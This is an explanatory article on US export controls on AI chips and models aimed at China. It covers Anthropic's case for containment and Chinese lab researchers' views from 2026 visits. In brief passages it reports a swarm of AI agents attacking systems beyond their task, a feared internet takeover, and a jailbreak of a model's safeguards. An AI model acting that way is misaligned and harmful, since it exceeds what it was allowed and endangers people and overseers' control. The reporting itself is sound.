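# Chinese AI researchers on Western AI safety arguments and the containment of China

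## The dispute, the people and the American restrictions

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. More recently, an American company and the US government have restricted who may use certain AI models. Most of these measures serve a policy of containment, which means keeping Chinese AI behind American AI by denying China chips, chipmaking tools, models or cloud access. Supporters defend containment partly on safety grounds. Many Chinese AI researchers and executives take American writing on AI safety seriously, but most of those who speak publicly on the subject disagree that it justifies containment.

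A researcher at a Chinese lab may write code with Claude, the AI model of the San Francisco company Anthropic, and admire Anthropic's published research, yet object strongly to its China policy, which bars the researcher's employer from being a customer. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from restricted countries kept reaching its services, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

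The dispute is over three premises of US policy: that AI built in China is inherently dangerous, that containing it is an appropriate response, and that the race to advanced AI can have only one winner. Under the third premise, the race is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Somebody who fears a powerful model in the hands of the Chinese military may still doubt that chip bans make anyone safer, and may also be willing to keep some chips from that military while believing that several countries can prosper with advanced AI. The word "inherently" also matters. If testers find weak protections in a particular Chinese model, that is evidence about that model, and a conclusion about Chinese AI as such needs further argument.

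### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and the time available to run them, and serving it to users takes more. Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the heavy calculation in AI work. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known GPUs.

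Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A developer that releases the weights openly lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and cannot take it back. A developer that keeps the weights private runs the model on servers it controls and can refuse customers. Claude's weights are private, while Chinese labs have released the weights of many of their strongest models.

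Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so keeping the weights private does not fully prevent distillation.

In this dispute, export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to foreigners and, in 2026, some foreign access to AI models. US law defines "export" broadly enough that an American company can export a controlled technology by giving a foreign employee in California access to it.

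Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a system does something harmful because a person wants it to. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, measures that stop a model or service from helping with harmful acts. A Chinese scientist can be very worried about loss of control without being persuaded by American warnings about misuse by China.

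### Who speaks in China

"Chinese researchers" is not one voice. The people closest to the technology work at a handful of companies:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and releases its models with open weights.
- Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also in Beijing and formerly called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models.
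- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models.

Researchers at these labs mostly speak about technical work, and they speak as employees. Founders such as Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot have to find chips, money and customers, so when they comment on American policy, they are also commenting on their companies' prospects.

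Senior university scientists, such as the Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have more freedom to discuss the direction of the whole field. Some take part in unofficial dialogues, where experts or former officials from two countries talk but cannot bind their governments. Government advisers, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua, sit on expert committees and help shape regulation, so their statements are closer to official policy, though not official themselves. State media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the newspaper *Global Times*, publish what the party and government want people at home and abroad to hear, so their editorials are poor evidence of what an engineer at DeepSeek thinks.

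The groups overlap. Tang Jie is both a Tsinghua professor and a founder of Z.ai, so Tang's remarks could belong under either heading.

### Chip controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It usually requires exporters to obtain a license rather than banning sales outright, and it announces how it will judge applications. A "presumption of denial" is close to a ban in practice, while "case-by-case review" leaves officials free to approve a sale.

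The first Trump administration had worked mostly company by company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a chronology written for Congress. It put firms such as Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need licenses for controlled goods. In 2020 BIS also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The Biden administration went further and controlled whole classes of technology for China as a country. The main steps since then are these:

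- On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed license requirements on exports to China of certain advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer products. It also restricted "U.S. persons" from helping Chinese factories develop or produce certain semiconductors, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records. The stated aim, which BIS repeated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used the H800. The 2022 controls remain the basis of the system, with the revisions below.

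- In October 2023 BIS changed the test for a controlled chip. It now looked at total processing performance, a measure of raw computing power, and at performance density, which relates that power to the size of the chip. The A800 and H800 failed the new test, and Nvidia announced another set of chips for China, including the H20. From November 2023 exporters also needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went to a third country. That requirement is still in force, as BIS confirmed in guidance of May 31, 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes.

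- In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data, and on equipment for advanced chip packaging. It put 140 more Chinese organizations on the Entity List. High-bandwidth memory was still on the list of controlled items in November 2026.

- On January 15, 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries were exempt from licensing, most other countries had limits on the computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted access to the weights of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

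- In 2025 the Trump administration first required a license for the H20 and then, in August, approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. It also imposed a license requirement on chip-design software and dropped it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

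- On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule has no effect in December 2026.

- On January 15, 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). President Trump had announced the change in December 2025. The arrangement brings the US government a payment of 25 percent, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. No later rule has reversed this policy,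 but sales have stalled. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17, 2026 that the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, as The Express Tribune's report under the same headline (2026) noted.

- On November 19, 2026, a rule on remote access took effect. Until then a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in a foreign data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide "significant" compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

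The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Officials review license applications case by case. Data centers already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what customers see.

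The same rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have factories elsewhere make their advanced chips.

In 2026, the United States has therefore moved toward allowing licensed sales of the H200 to Chinese buyers while restricting their rented access to the same class of chip. Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to them. Congress may tighten the rules further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) lists Senate bills that would let Congress review chip licenses, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands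 and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. None of these bills had become law when the November rule came out.

### Restrictions on using American models

Anthropic's ownership ban of September 4, 2025 is a company policy in its terms of service, and no US law required it. Companies based in China were already barred from using Claude, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. The new terms also exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in a country Anthropic does not serve. A Singapore firm with a Chinese majority owner lost its right to buy Claude. The foreign subsidiaries of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* names in its summary of a *Financial Times* report,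 may have lost it too. Because the ban depends on who owns the customer, it does not cover a Chinese citizen working for an American company in California.

Anthropic said its main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and it mentioned distillation as a further risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for export controls in several essays. The announcement has no end date and was still on Anthropic's website in 2026. A company can change its terms more quietly than a government can change a rule, so the ban's exact form in December 2026 is less certain than that of the federal measures.

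The US government's own restriction on model access was broader and lasted 18 days. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on a single company without writing a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Canadian as well as Chinese citizens, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

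Accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and reported a concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak is one way a foreign intelligence service might get help that the safeguards would otherwise block.

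Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, 2026, and it is not in force as of December 2026. He told Anthropic in a letter that a license was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Companies in China were still barred from the two models, because Anthropic's own terms excluded them before and after the order.

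## The case for containing Chinese AI, as its advocates make it

Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies fits an argument its leaders have made. Dario Amodei set out the core of it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a 17 percent fall in Nvidia's share price. He returned to the subject a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, turned the argument into a policy program. Amodei then tied it to a proposal for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November.

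The argument that runs through these texts has five steps:

1. AI systems that outdo almost all people at almost all tasks will probably exist within a few years. This is an empirical forecast.
2. Such systems will give decisive military and economic power to a country that has them when its rivals do not. This is also an empirical forecast, but harder to check in advance.
3. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would use that power for repression at home and coercion abroad. This is a political judgment about one government. It comes with a moral claim, that elected governments should hold such power and authoritarian ones should not.
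4. Advanced chips are the input that outsiders can most easily keep from China. This is an empirical claim about supply chains and enforcement.
5. A secure lead would give democracies time to develop AI carefully. This is a political judgment, because it depends on what companies and governments do with the time.

If all five claims hold, the United States and its allies should keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China and stop it from getting around the controls.

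### Powerful AI soon, and what it would bring

In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. The forecast rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers put more compute into training them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.

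Amodei argued that chips still mattered a great deal, although some readers had concluded otherwise when DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million for the model underlying R1. He estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of any given level of ability about fourfold each year, so a cheap model at the end of 2024 was roughly in line with that trend. Developers put the savings into smarter models, spending as much as before or more. A Chinese lab with efficient methods would therefore be a much stronger competitor with a million chips than with fifty thousand.

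Amodei then described two possible worlds. In one, China gets millions of chips, and both countries have what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubted that this balance would last, because China could direct more talent and capital to military uses and has a large industrial base. In the other, China does not get the chips, and for a time only the United States and its allies have such systems. Because AI can help build better AI, they might then be able to keep their lead.

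By 2026 Anthropic could point to existing systems. It wrote in the May paper that the Chinese military was already buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also wrote that its own Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April, had since helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers can also use a model that finds security flaws. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos Preview first, the CCP would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

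Members of the Trump administration describe the stakes in similar terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). In his essay that month, Amodei endorsed Bessent's view of the danger and named AI-driven drones as one way China could come to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage at length in *The Race to What?*.

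### What the Communist Party would do with it

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch cameras, read letters and make arrests, and there are only so many people to do this. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that limit and automate repression on a far larger scale. Its main evidence is Xinjiang, where state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. The company adds that China exports such technology to other autocratic governments, and that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and hacking.

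This record supports a prediction about how the party would use stronger systems, but the moral claim is separate. Anthropic believes that the country where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and that this responsibility "should rest with democratically elected governments". Someone could accept the whole account of Xinjiang and still want an international body, or nobody, to have that responsibility.

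In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also worried about democratic governments turning AI on their own citizens. He supported new civil liberties legislation and urged great caution over autonomous weapons, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. But he argues that voters, courts and a free press give people in a democracy some means of stopping abuse, while people in China have far fewer.

### Why the argument centers on chips

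A country needs talent, data, energy and compute to build frontier models. Anthropic grants that China has the first three, including "world-class talent" in its labs and abundant, cheap energy. But China doesn't have enough advanced chips, and a few companies in the United States and allied countries control most of the technology needed to make them. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate that compute mattered more than energy or talent (Chhabra, 2025).

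Anthropic's May paper cites one analysis that put Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to another, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

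Supporters of the controls have answers to the usual doubts about whether such a policy can work:

- Smuggling. In 2025 Amodei accepted that China could obtain tens of thousands of chips illegally. He thought millions were another matter, because $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $100 billion cannot easily be.

- Chinese ingenuity. Some observers expect scarcity to push Chinese labs toward better algorithms. Anthropic replies that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use chips. A lab with more compute can try more ideas and then gets more out of each one that works.

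- Chinese chipmaking. Controls might drive China to build its own industry faster. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on this years before the controls began, and that its chipmakers still lag.

Anthropic also cites executives at leading Chinese labs, who have said that a shortage of compute holds them back and blame the export controls. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic says the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to influence Washington.

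Advocates who say the controls work have to explain why Chinese models were only months behind in 2026. Anthropic says Chinese companies get around the controls by using smuggled chips or renting chips in foreign data centers, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. As an example of smuggling, it cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The company asked Washington to fund enforcement, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment, restrict access to foreign data centers and clarify in law that this kind of distillation is illegal. The remote-access rule of November 2026 largely met one of these requests.

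### Slowing down at home while denying chips abroad

In September 2026 Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, which can look inconsistent with a policy meant to keep America ahead. One reason was that since about that summer, AI systems had been doing enough of the work of building their successors to make progress drastically faster. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

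The two policies fit together because chip controls lengthen the lead that lets democracies slow down. According to Bauschard, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If Chinese labs are six months behind and American labs take an extra year over safety, the Chinese labs pass them, and developers whom Amodei expects to take less care then have the most advanced systems. If the Chinese labs are two years behind, American labs can take the same extra year and still be ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had described such a lead as a buffer that democracies could use to be more careful.

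This explains why the September essay contains both a plan for restraint and a list of restrictions. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centers abroad. Amodei believed that these measures, if done well, would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Global Times, which was hostile to this forecast, reprinted it in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

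Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His November sequel included a speed limit on AI that builds AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. In the May paper, Anthropic had hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would cover several such waits.

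On this view, a close race is dangerous even if America wins it. When two labs are level, each has a reason to release its next model before testing it properly, and their governments have a reason to let them. Anthropic also argued that safety practice at Chinese labs lagged behind the growing concern among Chinese researchers, noting that only 3 of 13 leading labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025.

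Other American writers reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, so it can adopt safety rules without losing its lead.

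### Talks with Beijing

None of these texts rules out talking to China. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts "when possible", arguing that everyone has an interest in AI being safe wherever it is built. But it expects these talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage, because Beijing would then have more reason to cooperate. In its favorable scenario for 2028, the United States uses its lead as leverage on AI governance and trade.

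Amodei's September plan ended with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", and he stressed how hard it would be to check that each side kept its commitments. China's foreign ministry objected to the essay within days, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). In November Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

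Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable in that essay. In December he said he would support a global freeze if it included China and outsiders could verify it, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). None of these texts proposes giving up the chip controls in exchange for talks, and Amodei wants to negotiate with the controls in place.

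### How the argument changed between 2025 and late 2026

The call to deny China chips has hardly changed, though Amodei has if anything become blunter in making it. When the Trump administration moved to allow H200 sales in January 2026, he compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The reasons and aims behind the call have changed more.

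In January 2025 Amodei described the danger as mainly military. He wrote in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, only to prevent it from gaining military dominance. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic also wanted America and its allies to lead in AI adoption and worldwide sales. In the paper's favorable scenario, Chinese AI companies win almost no customers outside a small group of autocracies. The paper also gives distillation nearly as much attention as chips, whereas in 2025 Amodei had declined to take a position on distillation.

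The forecast also changed. In the first essay, powerful AI was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, while in the later paper Anthropic expected it by 2028. Jeffrey Ding discusses this shift in his ChinAI critique, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

By September 2026, loss of control had become central to the argument. The 2025 essay was about who would have powerful AI and barely discussed whether anybody could control it. In the later essay, Amodei argued that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Alignment risks are the risks that AI systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend. Containment was now supposed to guard against an accident in China as well as a Chinese victory, and to make an American slowdown feasible.

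### The party, the labs and the researchers

Amodei and Anthropic say repeatedly that their quarrel is with the Chinese state. Amodei said the people at DeepSeek seemed like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", and he did not regard them as adversaries. His concern was that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that he singled out China because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state, and that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it "deeply respects the Chinese people" and what the country's AI community has achieved.

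The wording sometimes blurs this distinction. In the same paper, "the CCP's AI efforts" are close behind the American frontier, although the models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The heading of the unfavorable scenario refers to a "CCP-controlled AI ecosystem". In September, Amodei wrote of "CCP-associated projects", which could mean a military program or any lab in China. A Moonshot researcher cannot tell from these passages whether they describe Moonshot as a private company under an authoritarian government or as an arm of that government.

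Anthropic's main reason for its ownership ban is that the state can compel companies to cooperate. If so, a lab's good intentions give little protection, and a strong model built by well-meaning people still adds to the state's power. The policy therefore targets companies even though the complaint is about the party. The accusations about distillation, however, concern the labs' own conduct. Anthropic calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage".

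### Two other American strategies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made many of the same arguments before Amodei did, in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and expected it to speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems would soon follow. Like Amodei, he believed that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage, and that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time for safety work. He worried most about theft, and thought American labs guarded their model weights and research secrets so poorly that they were in effect handing them to China. He also expected the US government to take over the final stage of development, whereas Amodei wants companies to keep building AI under stricter rules.

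*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, shares the premise that superintelligence could decide the balance of power. The three expect that if one country tried to monopolize superintelligence, a rival that saw the attempt coming would sabotage it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centers. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it can deter both sides from trying. They still want the United States to compete hard and to track advanced chips closely. But much of their case for tracking chips is about terrorists and rogue states, and they think China has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of such groups.

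## What researchers at Chinese labs say about American labs and AI risk

Anthropic's staff appear to have little contact with people at the Chinese labs the company wants to contain. In June 2026 two managers at DeepSeek told a visitor that they had never met anyone from Anthropic. The best first-hand evidence of what people in Chinese labs think comes from a group of American and British writers and AI researchers who toured the labs for nine days in late April and early May 2026.

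### The visitors and their hosts

The group went to Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Its members met staff from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance, and from less famous model builders such as the phone and car maker Xiaomi and the payments company Ant Group. Five of them wrote accounts that cover attitudes to American labs or to AI risk:

- Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, wrote *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, in Interconnects, a newsletter.
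- Kevin Xu, who follows Chinese technology, wrote in a newsletter with a confusingly similar name, Interconnected.
- Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, wrote *Mandate of AI* (2026).
- Alex Colville, a British analyst of Chinese AI and state media, wrote *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, in China Chatbot.
- Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who already knew people at several of the labs, wrote *Eight Days in China* (2026).

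Xu estimates that the visitors spoke to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading labs. Many of these researchers were doctoral students, typically in their mid-twenties, who were officially interns. Such interns stay at a lab for a year or two and have full access to its data and chips. Most had never studied abroad but could discuss technical matters in English. That helped because, as Lambert told a reader of Interconnects, only about 30 percent of the visitors spoke Mandarin.

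Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, and others over pizza or in hotel lobbies. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert told the podcast host Grace Shao that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in, with more at the bigger companies. Some researchers had their managers in the room. He thought the labs had agreed to the visits because they wanted to look good to Western audiences, and that visitors had to be polite to be let in. The group did not ask its hosts about smuggled chips. Xu merged most of what he heard into composite observations, so readers can rarely trace a remark in his account to a specific company.

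Colville warned readers that the people he met were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, covered the trip and quoted an anonymous person the group had met. This person called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The person also said that Chinese technical experience was ahead of the visitors' own, but made an exception for "top American AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic".

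The five accounts describe many of the same conversations, and some of the writers commented on each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate visits would be. But the accounts can be checked against some outside sources. Zhang Chi, who worked at Seed, ByteDance's AI division, from 2025 to 2026 before moving to Peking University, spoke under his own name to the podcast host Chang Che in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Other Western visitors talked to people at the labs in July 2026.

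### American tools and American judges

Almost everybody the group met was using Claude, despite Anthropic's ban. Some told Lambert that they also built with their own companies' coding tools, from Moonshot or Z.ai, but "all of them" mentioned Claude. Surprisingly few mentioned Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude, which was becoming popular in San Francisco. According to Wang, researchers reached Claude through workarounds called "transfer stations". Colville met technicians using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build their own labs' models. One typed his instructions in English rather than Chinese.

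When Che asked Zhang whether everybody in Chinese AI was now using Claude Code, Zhang said no, and that he preferred Copilot, another American product. But he agreed that basically everybody was using American coding agents. He also expected future ByteDance models to be partly written with Claude, because the company's international divisions could use it through the coding tool Cursor. Zhang thought this was legal, but it is less clear whether Anthropic's ownership rule permits it.

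Chinese developers use Claude because they think it is the best tool for the job, and they also respect American institutions. One researcher told Colville that his lab judged new models by what Western evaluators said about them, naming Artificial Analysis, SemiAnalysis and Lambert's Interconnects, because people did not consider Chinese benchmarks reliable. Another, who was responsible for training AI agents, said his team had drawn on the work of METR, an American institute that tests what AI systems can do on their own, when it wrote its internal safety framework. So at least one Chinese lab has used American safety research to guide its work without any government asking it to.

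Researchers also follow the American discussion closely. Everyone White spoke to read X every day, although the Chinese government blocks it. The American podcaster Nathan Labenz, who visited in July, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that he had heard some companies give their staff the software needed to get around the block. The DeepSeek managers who had never met anyone from Anthropic said their team listened to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and read the essayist Gwern Branwen. Both discuss the dangers of advanced AI at length, so the team has probably heard the American arguments.

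### Behind the Americans

Wang found that almost nobody in the Chinese labs would call China a "near-peer" in AI, as people in Washington often do. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April, the Chinese AI enthusiasts Wang followed were trying to work out how good Anthropic's Mythos Preview was, rather than comparing V4 to the best American models. They couldn't use Mythos Preview, so they were reading the 245-page report Anthropic had published on it.

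Zhang was gloomier still. He told Che that the gap with American labs was growing, and that the students and colleagues around him agreed. On paper, he said, every big Chinese technology company has a model that nearly matches the American frontier, because teams train for the benchmarks by which their managers judge them. In his own work he did not find the Chinese models useful at all. He gave several reasons for the gap:

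- Speed. He had heard a rumor that Google could complete a full round of training in three months, while ByteDance needed about six. He put this down largely to chips.

- Users. People around the world give American models important work to do, and the companies learn from the results. Chinese models start out weaker, so people trust them with less and the companies learn less.

- Data. Many Chinese companies rely on distillation instead of paying experts to write good answers, which is quick but leaves them without a data operation of their own.

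Zhang added that executives at Z.ai and MiniMax, which had recently gone public, would disagree and say their companies were catching up. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since the executives have investors to consider and Zhang had just left the industry for a university because he found the work boring.

A lab's modesty about its position does little to settle the dispute over containment. Wang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that China was about seven months behind. Chinese engineers may feel that is a long way, but Anthropic considers it dangerously close because it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months.

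The accounts are more directly relevant to the idea of a race with one winner. According to Wang, people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all", and Lambert wrote that the harsh geopolitical talk common in America had not reached the researchers he met. The competitor they feared was ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot dominates the Chinese market. Zhang said the leaders of ByteDance's Seed wanted their models to rank with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but thought first place in China was a more realistic goal. These accounts describe ordinary commercial rivalry and don't show what the Chinese government wants from these companies, which is what Amodei worries about.

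### "AGI is when the AI can replace me"

American labs often define their goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in grand terms. Xu asked researchers at several Chinese labs what they meant by AGI, and more than a few answered, "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" They did not seem worried. They wondered whether people could build a machine more capable than themselves, and said that if so, they would happily do something else. A Moonshot researcher joked that AGI was the friends you make along the way. In Z.ai's showroom, a screen displayed a message that the company's progress toward AGI was 42 percent and always would be, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

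The modest definition of AGI was still common in July, when Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute visited labs around the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues, he reported that labs defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

A technician at Moonshot told Colville that he worried more about AI's effect on the job market than about existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. In July, Labenz heard similar worries outside the labs from people who said they were taking up AI partly because they feared losing their jobs to somebody who used it better. He also heard of a software engineer who had lost his job to AI and now drove for a ride-hailing company, but he could not confirm the story.

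White, who was on the same trip as Colville, came away with a different impression. In eight days no one described their work on AI agents as building tools to replace their colleagues, and he concluded that people in China see AI as a way for individuals to do more. Both reports can be true, because a researcher can measure AI against his own job without wanting to put his colleagues out of work. But White also thought that China largely lacked the American anxiety about jobs, while several other visitors heard people express it.

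Moonshot's technicians also told Colville that AI safety research was "overrated". They argued that the company had too little compute to build anything superintelligent, so it had little reason to study the dangers of superintelligence in its models. This is a claim about Moonshot's models in the spring of 2026, and someone could accept it while believing that a superintelligent system would be very dangerous. The argument also weakens as the company's models become more capable. In April, Moonshot's best model had about 1 trillion parameters. By July the company had released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, according to South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026).

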